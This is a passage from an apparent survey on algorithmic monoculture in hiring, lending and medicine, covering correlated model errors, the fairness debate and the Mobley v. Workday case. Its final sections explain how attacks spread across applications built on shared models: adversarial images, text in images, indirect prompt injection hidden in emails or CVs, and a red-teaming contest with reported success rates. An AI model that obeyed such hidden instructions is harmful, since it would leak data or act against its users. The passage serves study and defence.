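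The results also changed when Kim and colleagues simulated actual hiring, in which each of 30 firms could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. A shared model can't reduce the number of people hired here, because a firm that loses its first choice makes an offer to someone else. Applicants who were hired did best when all the firms used the same model, because the few applicants the model favoured received many offers and could take the job they liked most. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. With random choice, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to be hired as those who sent one, but with a shared model only about twice as likely.

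Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model, because they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. They did best with the latest model from each company. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection would, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Records of real applications also show homogenization. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analyses data from pymetrics, a company whose models screen applicants for employers. It finds that people who sent between 2 and 13 applications were considerably more likely to get the same outcome every time than they would have been if the outcomes were independent. This is better evidence than a simulation that homogenization occurs in practice. But the baseline is again independence, so the result leaves open how much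 of the agreement reflects real differences between applicants.

### Whether difficult cases explain the excess

All the results above that rely on independence have this weakness. Even systems that have nothing in common tend to fail together on noisy recordings and hard questions.

Suppose three systems each fail on 20% of cases. A quarter of the cases are hard, and each system fails on 70% of those but on only 3.3% of the rest. Within each kind of case, the systems fail independently. All three then fail on 0.25 × 0.7³ + 0.75 × 0.033³, or about 8.6% of cases. If failures were independent across all cases, the rate would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The ratio of these rates, H, is almost 11, even though the systems share nothing except the cases they were tested on.

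The numbers in this example follow a model that Toups and colleagues fitted to their own data. They could reproduce the systemic failures they observed only if about a quarter of the cases were around 3.5 times as hard as average, which they considered quite extreme. They also checked difficulty directly. For one set of faces, ten people had labelled the emotion in each picture. Systems failed together more often on pictures that people disagreed about, but H was above 1 even for pictures on which everyone agreed. In the dermatology data, the two models' results were almost exactly what independence would predict on the images that both doctors had judged correctly. Difficulty for humans thus explained part of the excess for the faces and perhaps most of it for the dermatology images.

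Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made the problem central. (Nikhil Garg was also one of the researchers behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.) They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time:

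P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

The number θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, and aᵢ reflects how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Each item is one answer option, so the method can also account for unusually tempting wrong answers, such as Sydney. Jo and colleagues subtracted each predicted probability from what the model did, then measured whether these differences were correlated between models. A positive correlation means that two models agree more than their abilities and the items' difficulty can explain.

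Models on both leaderboards appeared strongly correlated when the baseline did not account for question difficulty. When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. On this evidence alone, much of what earlier studies had called monoculture was only a tendency for models to get the same hard questions wrong.

But their second experiment shows that this baseline can also err in the other direction. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training, they found almost no excess correlation. When they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. The method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the method classifies the affected questions as hard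 and doesn't count the shared errors as excess correlation.

Suppose all three spoken-digit services learned from recordings with few Scottish speakers, and so all three fail on Scottish accents. A baseline that estimates difficulty from these services will treat Scottish recordings as difficult. We would need a fourth service that handles them well, or a human listener, to discover that the problem lies in the services. Jo and colleagues found the same effect in a controlled test with models that predict income, where a set of similar models looked uncorrelated until the researchers added other kinds of models.

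They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, it could assign each question a hidden type that specifies exactly which models will fail on it. The models would then be independent given the type, and the measured excess would always be zero. A more detailed baseline is therefore not always better, and researchers have to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to set aside.

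For the HELM leaderboard, Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity. For the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a more varied set of 451 models, they conclude that some monoculture exists. When they allowed for two kinds of ability, the models split into two clusters. These tended to match the models' developers and families, but not their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

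### Which comparison to use

Toups and colleagues considered a baseline that accounts for difficulty but chose one that assumes systems fail independently. They argue that difficulty depends on the observer, since a picture that is easy for people can be hard for models, and that a person whom every system fails suffers the same harm whatever the cause. Both points are right, but they justify measuring how common systemic failure is, not attributing it to a shared model. The right baseline depends on which of these a study is trying to do.

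| Question | Suitable comparison | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How many people have no working alternative? | None: use the rate of systemic failure itself | It gives no information about the cause |
| Do failures fall on the same people more than error rates imply? | Independent failures, as in H | Hard cases raise H even if systems share nothing |
| Do the models have more in common than a tendency to fail on hard cases? | A baseline that includes difficulty | A blind spot that all the models share looks like difficulty |
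| Has automation made systemic failure more common? | Human decisions on the same cases | People may agree because of shared prejudice |
| Would separate models fail fewer people completely? | Different models of similar accuracy on the same cases | Such models may not exist or may be costly to test |

A public body that has to help people rejected by every bank needs the first number but no baseline. A regulator considering whether to make banks use different models needs the last comparison, because H might stay high after the change. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation comes closest to providing that comparison. It excluded 75% of applicants under one shared model and about 20% under a mixture, although the models in the mixture differed in accuracy. None of these comparisons can establish whether the outcome is unjust, which also depends on why people were rejected and what they are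 owed.

Measuring systemic failure requires linking each person's results across the bank, the hospital and the employer, which privacy rules may prevent. Group-level H can be calculated without linking records, but it can miss the people whom every system fails.

### Similar style and similar substance

Two outputs can also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with failure. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026. He measured the similarity of programs within each contest by comparing the literal text of the code and, separately, by using a code-search model that places programs close together when they do the same thing, even if their variable names differ.

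Burtch found that the text of the programs became steadily more alike after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but found no such trend in their approach. The clearest change was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets other people reproduce a program's random choices. Programmers had long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of programs with a seed that used 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026. Variable names and the code for loading data also converged, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not.

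Burtch's explanation is that people decide the things they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. A contestant may ask for a particular algorithm, for example, without mentioning the random seed. The result might therefore not hold in other settings. Kaggle rewards contestants for finding something their rivals have missed, but someone who only wants a bug fixed may leave the whole method to the assistant. Even on Kaggle, by one of Burtch's two measures, approaches were somewhat more similar in contests with more AI-written code, though this effect was about half the size of the effect on style.

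When AI systems make more of the decisions, they can also share faults. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that work together under a coordinating agent. When the groups wrote code, different model families produced the same security vulnerabilities, so an attacker could exploit the same flaw in different programs. Mixing models within a group did not remove the problem.

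If two employers use the same model to write rejection letters, the letters will sound alike, but little harm will follow. If both ask it to choose the ten best candidates without defining "best", they leave the criteria to the model and are more likely to reject the same people. If each employer writes its own criteria, it keeps more control over the decision, although the model may still misread the same CVs for both.

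## Whether it is unfair for many decision-makers to share a model

The rate of systemic failure measures how many people every system fails, but not whether anyone has wronged them. Critics say that a monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or similar models, wrongs the people it rejects by leaving them nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that most versions of this objection fail. One case they discuss is Kyle Behm's, which Cathy O'Neil described in a 2016 book. One employer after another rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

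### The objection from systemic exclusion

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman set out the best-known version in 2022. They don't think an arbitrary decision is usually wrong in itself. If one employer's algorithm penalises an irrelevant detail in a CV, the applicant can go elsewhere. They object when the same arbitrary decision meets her everywhere. With a premise that Creel added later, the argument runs roughly as follows:

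1. All the employers in a sector use the same model.
2. The model gives some people low scores for no good reason.
3. So every employer rejects those people.
4. Losing every opportunity of some kind, or systemic exclusion, is far worse than losing one.
5. The employers could reduce systemic exclusion at little cost.
6. So it is wrong for them all to rely on the model.

The first premise is exaggerated, but large vendors do exist. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that 700 companies used the hiring vendor HireVue, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. They also cited a study of human recruiters in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. When bias is that uneven, an applicant whom one firm treats badly has a good chance of fairer treatment at another, but a shared model could take that chance away.

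Creel's fifth premise draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone it burdens could reasonably reject it. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues that excluded people could reasonably reject a monoculture if a feasible, cheap alternative would leave fewer people excluded, rather than just different people. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so that an applicant whom one firm screens out might get through at the next.

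Bommasani and colleagues instead draw on Elizabeth Anderson's relational egalitarianism, which holds that equality is mainly about people relating to each other as equals, and less about how much each person has. They worry that a shared model may "reinscribe social hierarchy" if the same people lose every time. This concern could remain even if the number of losers stayed the same, because it is about who loses repeatedly. They accept that every employer may be right to reject certain applicants, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

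### Why a shared ranking need not leave more people jobless

Hedden and Raghavan deny that the third premise follows from the first two. If two firms share a ranking and each hires one person, the first takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up, whom the first firm turned down. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

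Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C goes without a job only when C comes last, which happens in 2 of the 6. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6, or 36, pairs of rankings, and C misses out in 12 of them:

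| Firm 1 hires | Firm 1 rankings with that result | Firm 2 prefers | Firm 2 rankings with that preference | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B to C | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | A to C | 3 | 6 |

C has a one in three chance of not being hired whether the firms share an algorithm (2 of 6 rankings) or use separate ones (12 of 36 pairs of rankings). Separate algorithms both rank C last in only 4 of the 36 pairs, but C can also lose without coming last in either ranking. For example, if Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, neither firm hires C.

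Hedden and Raghavan reach a similar conclusion about groups. If nothing is known about the algorithms, a given group is equally likely to get no jobs whether employers share one algorithm or use a mixture. If every available algorithm ranks all members of some group last, sharing one guarantees that some group gets no jobs, while a mixture may give every group some. Sharing is safer if no algorithm is that biased, because it guarantees that every group gets some jobs, while a mixture could still exclude a group by accident. Hiring audits of language models have found gaps of a few percentage points, sometimes more. These gaps are much smaller than if a whole group were ranked last, so neither extreme is a good guide to today's models.

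### Where the reply depends on its assumptions

The reply assumes that firms fill a fixed number of jobs, that they have a full ranking to work down, and that they set no minimum score. Relaxing these assumptions can bring the objection back.

Suppose three banks lend to anyone whose score passes a fixed threshold, and 60% of applicants pass at each bank. If the banks share one model, 40% of applicants can't borrow anywhere. If they use three independent models, only 0.4³, or 6.4%, can't. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the banks simply make more loans in the second case. If the banks together could fund only 60 loans for every 100 applicants, they would have to raise the threshold, and 40 of them would again get no loan.

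This answer works well for jobs, since using a variety of algorithms probably wouldn't create more of them. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending as a first approximation, because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend. That is less convincing, since a bank that finds more creditworthy customers can often raise more money.

Much hiring software only scores or shortlists applicants and leaves the final choice to people. Creel holds that an applicant has had a chance only if a human considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They think a place on a shortlist is worth little without the job, though they concede that it can bring confidence and interview practice.

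But a shared shortlist can also affect how many people get jobs. If 20 firms have one vacancy each and all interview the same 15 people, at least five vacancies stay open until the firms consider other applicants. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a small caveat. The effect is probably small if firms quickly return to the applicants they passed over, and larger if they readvertise or leave the job unfilled.

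The same people might also be rejected year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that different algorithms can have that effect too. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again and B is still unemployed. They add that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work. That helps people who can change whatever counts against them, but it would not have helped Behm if the algorithm was reacting to a lasting health condition.

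### Goods that are not scarce

When the number of jobs is fixed and a model wrongly rejects one applicant, someone else gets the job. But one person can have a correct diagnosis, software that understands their speech, or a bank account without taking it from anyone else. In these cases, an error in a shared model can deny people a benefit that everyone could have had, and nobody gains from the loss.

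Suppose two hospitals use models that each miss 10% of tumours. If they use the same model on the same scans, a second opinion finds none of the tumours that the first one missed. If the models' errors are independent, both miss only 1% of tumours. But a second, independent model also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, the two together would flag 9.75% of them.

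The audit of commercial speech services by Toups and colleagues gives more realistic numbers, and it shows that a shared model can help most users while leaving more people with no alternative. On one set of spoken digits, the share of recordings that no service recognized correctly would have risen from 12.9% to 21.7% if all three companies had used the most accurate of their models. But users of the two less accurate services who never try a second one would have benefited.

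Access to a bank account is the clearest case. If several banks use one model to match customers' faces to their identity documents, a person whose face it can't match may be unable to open an account at any of them. A different model at one bank would let her open one without excluding anyone else. This meets Creel's condition that the alternative must reduce exclusion rather than shift it to someone else, which is hard to do when the number of jobs is fixed. A bank can also meet the condition by letting her prove her identity in person, even if every bank keeps the same model.

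Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument depends on scarcity. Every film awards show can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would exclude more people. They expect competition to limit the effect, because audiences would lose interest in a show that repeated the last one's results. Banks have less reason to differ, since few people would choose a bank because it recognises faces that other banks can't. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Their reply is therefore strongest for hiring and university admissions, and doesn't show that sharing a model is harmless elsewhere.

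### How sharing a better model can lead to worse hires

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, firms that share a model may hire the wrong people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. In their setup, two firms hire one person each. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can use its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives all its users the same ranking.

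In an invented example, three people apply, and one of them is outstanding. A firm's own recruiters rank her first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over the case where it chooses first and the case where it chooses second.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
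|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40.0% chance of hiring her, down from 40.6% when neither used it. The chance that either firm hires her falls from about 81% to 80%. When one firm's recruiters overlook her, the other firm's recruiters still assess her separately, but when the algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her. The chance that either firm hires her is highest, at 85%, when only one firm uses the algorithm.

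The harm disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In this example, sharing it is better than using two sets of recruiters once it ranks her first more than 62.5% of the time. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also modest. In one example with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower than if both firms had used humans. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one common model of ranking errors, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

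### Who gains when many firms compete

The effect is much larger in a market with many firms, according to Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. Each applicant has a true value, v, but firms see only a score that includes an error. If they share a model, they all see the same score, v + X. If each of m firms uses a different model, firm f sees v + X_f, where each firm's error is independent. Firms make offers to everyone above a cutoff, P, set so that all the jobs are filled, and applicants take the offer they like best. An applicant therefore gets a job if

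v + X > P (shared model), or

v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P′ (different models)

The cutoff P′ is higher than P because applicants have several chances to get a lucky score. The higher cutoff keeps the number of people who get jobs the same in both cases.

In one of Peng and Garg's simulations, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and estimation errors between −0.5 and 0.5. With a shared model, the cutoff is 0.5 and an applicant's chance of a job equals her true value, so someone with a value of 0.8 has an 80% chance. When many firms each use a different model, nearly every applicant's luckiest error is close to 0.5, so luck no longer distinguishes applicants. The jobs then go almost entirely to people above the median, and the average value of those hired rises from about 0.67 towards 0.75, the highest possible.

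Firms do better with different models, but applicants on average do better with a shared one. This is because, as in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, applicants the shared model rates highly get many offers and can take their favourite. A shared model makes the strong applicant with a value of 0.8 more likely to get her favourite job, but it also gives her a 20% chance of getting no job.

A shared model also removes the benefit of sending extra applications, though in Kim and colleagues' simulation it only reduced that benefit. Peng and Garg consider this an advantage of sharing a model, because people with more money can often apply more widely. Among users of the Common App, a US university application system, those who submitted 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

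The advantage to firms of using different models depends on the models' errors being independent and very large errors being rare. If a few applicants get greatly inflated scores, each applicant's best score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof by Peng and Garg that hiring with many different models then approaches a lottery. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that both humans and algorithms make correlated errors, which reduces the benefit of using several of either. Different language models often give the same wrong answers, so the benefit may be much smaller than the theory predicts.

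Hedden and Raghavan also expect firms to look for their own information when it benefits them. They cite a proof that, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. Half the best possible value is a weak guarantee, although Hedden and Raghavan say the loss is usually much smaller. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that when some hires cost more than they produce, the best total can be positive while the actual total is negative, so no such ratio is meaningful.

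The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that firms sharing a model may learn less over time. Suppose a new training course produces excellent workers, but its first few graduates happen to do badly. If all employers share a model that learns from those results, they may all stop hiring its graduates and never discover the mistake. If employers learn separately, some may see better results and keep hiring them. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple choice between two options, that separate learners are more likely to identify the better one over a long enough period. The proof assumes that everyone can choose the same option, whereas employers can't all hire the same candidate. But separate learners also did better in simulations of hiring, where firms had to try lower-ranked candidates once others had taken the top ones.

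They argue that one model combining all the separate information could do as well as separate models or better. That would keep a single ranking without losing information, if someone could collect what every employer knows.

### Lotteries, gaming and audits

Some people object to a shared model because it fixes each applicant's chance of a job at 0 or 1. The philosopher John Broome argued that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. Building on this idea, *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024), by Jain, Creel and Wilson, proposes randomising between models that perform about equally well. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants rarely have equal claims. If two applicants deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin. A lottery also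 doesn't require different models, since employers that share one could choose at random between applicants with nearly equal scores.

Sharing a single model may also encourage gaming, meaning attempts to raise a score without becoming a better candidate, because the same trick works at every firm. With several models, an applicant could still game one firm's model.

Hedden and Raghavan also think that discrimination may be easier to detect in one shared system. An auditor can trace outcomes to a single ranking, whereas outcomes under many models also depend on how the rankings interact and who hires first. This helps only if the auditor can get the scores and knows which employers used them, and both points are in dispute in the main court case about shared hiring software.

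### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

Because Workday doesn't employ the applicants, the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law covered Workday. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

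In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Workday had argued that employers choose whether to turn on its AI features and that the effects would vary between employers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's AI recommendation system as one "unified policy", so the plaintiffs could try to prove its effect on all older applicants at once. Workday had also warned that the group could be enormous, since employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected.

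The order also bears on the argument about fixed jobs, because an applicant who seeks a change in Workday's practices doesn't have to show that she would have got the job. She has to show only that discrimination denied her an equal footing and that she intends to apply through Workday again. Her complaint therefore doesn't depend on whether a different system would have left fewer people unemployed. However, the lawsuit covers only part of what Creel objects to. The age claim concerns harm to older applicants as a group, so it wouldn't help someone whom every employer rejects for an arbitrary reason unrelated to any protected characteristic.

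Having a single vendor can also bring many applicants under one state's law. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California, report Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal another ruling, which had allowed applicants to bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. Disparate impact means a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Private lawsuits of this kind have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age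 Claim Class Action* notes.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class status for the claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. If Workday is right, much of the supposed monoculture may consist of employers that share an application website but screen applicants differently.

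Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from repeated rejection alone, since most applications fail anyway, but only comparing scores or outcomes by age could show whether the software treats older applicants fairly. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, and it will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

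## Attacks that reach many applications through their inputs

The failures described so far were mostly accidents, but attackers cause failures on purpose by choosing what a model reads or sees. When many applications run on one model, an input that fools one of them may fool others too. A successful attack can also do more damage, because these applications often have abilities that the task-specific models they replaced lacked.

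### From a spam filter to an assistant

Suppose the employer once had its own spam filter, trained on its own mail, that used the text of each message to label it spam or not spam. A spammer might fool the filter by misspelling words or adding harmless sentences, but that would only get an unwanted message into someone's inbox.

The employer now has an assistant built on a foundation model. It reads the mail, opens attachments, follows links, looks things up in personnel files and sends replies.

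| | The employer's own spam filter | Assistant built on a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text of messages | Messages, attachments, images, web pages, results from tools |
| Functions | Labels a message | Reads files, sends messages, makes bookings and purchases |
| Worst result of an attack | Spam gets through, or a real message goes missing | The attacker gets private files or money, or sends mail in an employee's name |
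| What an attacker can practise on | Usually only the filter itself | The same model in a public chatbot, or a similar model with public weights |

The assistant may well be better than the old filter at recognising spam. Its attack surface is larger because every type of input is another place to put hostile content, and every tool is something an attacker might get to use. (Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data, which is a separate problem.)

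### Attacks made on a public base model

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to an image will affect the output most. A company can keep its application secret, but if the application uses a public foundation model, the attacker already has a copy of an important part of it.

The application computes h(f(x)), where x is an image, f is the shared model that turns the image into features, and h is the part the builder added. If the attacker finds a small change δ that makes f(x + δ) very different from f(x), then h receives misleading features whatever its task is. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about h. The attack fails only if h makes little use of the features that changed, or if adaptation has altered f enough.

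Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested this with CLIP. They assumed an attacker who could neither see nor query the target application and had only a public CLIP image encoder, which computes features from images. They changed each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, to make CLIP's features for every patch as different as possible from the originals. They tested more than 20 models built on CLIP, covering four tasks. The table shows some results for one version of the attack. Each task has its own scoring scale.

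| Model and task | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| SAN, outlining objects | 54.1 | 6.1 |
| Detic, detecting familiar kinds of object | 51.1 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA, writing captions | 106.9 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA, answering questions about images | 54.1 | 37.6 |

The applications that relied most on CLIP's features generally suffered most. Object detectors have to rely on CLIP to recognise kinds of object that their training did not cover. Under the strongest attack, they kept an average of 29% of their original performance on familiar kinds, but only 14% on new ones. Models that answered questions kept 67%, perhaps because they can often guess the answer from the wording of the question.

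The attack also worked when the application's CLIP encoder had a different architecture from the attacker's. It transferred much less well when Hu and colleagues computed it on encoders of the same architecture that had been trained to classify images instead of matching them to text. This suggests that the applications were vulnerable more because of features they shared from pretraining than because of network design. However, the targets were all built on CLIP, so the experiment can't show how vulnerable unrelated models would be to the same images.

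Hu and colleagues computed a new change for each image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) instead looked for one pattern that an attacker could add to any image. They computed it from up to 64 public CLIP-style encoders, focusing at each step on those the pattern had not yet fooled. They then tested it on nine other encoders, from OpenAI and other developers, using eight image datasets.

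On average, the pattern removed 75.6% of the encoders' original accuracy, so an encoder that had been right 80% of the time would be right about 20% of the time. The best earlier method removed 51.6%. Accuracy fell by 48.4% when Huang and colleagues practised on one encoder, by 69.2% when they drew on 16, and by 75.6% when they drew on 64. Every new public encoder can therefore help an attacker, even against an encoder the attacker has never seen. An organisation might gain little protection by replacing OpenAI's CLIP with another developer's version.

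The pattern had more varied effects on larger systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. On one set of photographs, BLIP2 lost 64.1% of its captioning score and LLaVA lost 29.6%. On one set of questions, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0%. None of these is a leading model of late 2026. The attack also requires control over the exact pixels that reach the model, which is easier with an uploaded file than with a camera.

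### Printed words as an attack on vision

Another attack on CLIP used only a handwritten label. Bommasani and colleagues describe how CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a label reading "iPod". Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so reading those words probably helped CLIP during training. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs of fruit would have gained much less from learning to read.

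This causes trouble when an application uses only one of the modalities, or kinds of input, that its foundation model has learned. Suppose the bank builds an identity check on CLIP's features. Comparing faces is a purely visual task, but the features still respond to writing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that someone might evade face recognition by wearing clothes with printed text.

This sensitivity may survive adaptation if the bank's photographs of faces contain no writing, as the response to yellow squares often did in Salman and colleagues' experiments. The bank also might not think to test for it, since its task doesn't involve text.

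The apple example dates from 2021 and doesn't show how a current model would classify the same picture. But current models can read whole sentences in images and follow instructions, so text in a picture can now be used to give an agent instructions as well as to cause a wrong label.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection attacks use text to make a model disregard the instructions it should follow. At first, researchers mostly studied users who did this to a chatbot they were talking to. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider puts the text somewhere the model is likely to read it, such as a web page or an email. The user may be innocent and never see the text.

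The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. When the employer's assistant summarises a CV, that sequence contains the employer's instructions, the request and the CV. Suppliers mark which part came from whom and train the model to give the parts different authority. But this behaviour is learned, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat a sentence in the CV only as information about the applicant.

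The ability to follow instructions lets one foundation model serve the bank, the hospital and the employer through prompts alone, which made consolidation possible. Prompt injection exploits the same ability, so it doesn't work on the old spam filter, which can't follow instructions.

Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running unknown code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on their own test applications. The hostile text could come from a search result, an incoming email, a code library, or a passage the user had copied and pasted. In another example, they hid the instructions in an image.

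They say an attacker might steal private data, make a search assistant recommend a fraudulent website, or make it summarise a document falsely. An email assistant might also spread the attack by sending the hostile text to other people, whose assistants would then read it.

Prompt injection takes less skill than the attacks on images, since the attacker needs no copy of the model and little knowledge of machine learning. Greshake and colleagues also observed that attackers may only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. If so, a more capable model is more useful to an attacker who redirects it.

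### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, describes a public contest to attack agents. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed to make 22 models break the rules of 44 simulated applications. In one example, a contestant got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Contestants got every model to break its rules in every type of scenario they tested it on.

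Attacks through outside data, such as a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that contestants typed directly into the chat. The difference was largest when contestants tried to trigger a forbidden action, with success rates of 36.8% and 4.2%. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

The contest organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and reused them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, a new attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

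Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. Most attacks were specific to one model and one scenario, but some worked on other models or scenarios with hardly any changes. With one template, the attacker replaced only the harmful request and succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

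### Success rates in 2026

Suppliers now report rates of successful prompt injection in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The rates depend heavily on how many times the attacker can try. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

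If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 4.7%, this gives about 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the reported figure. For 100 attempts it gives more than 99%, while the reported figure is only 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who fails repeatedly in one application may therefore do better by trying the same attack on another.

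Anthropic's system cards from February and May 2026 also show how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) also reported those for Opus 4.6. Here, "safeguards" means protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
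| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | |
| Opus 4.8, using a browser | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

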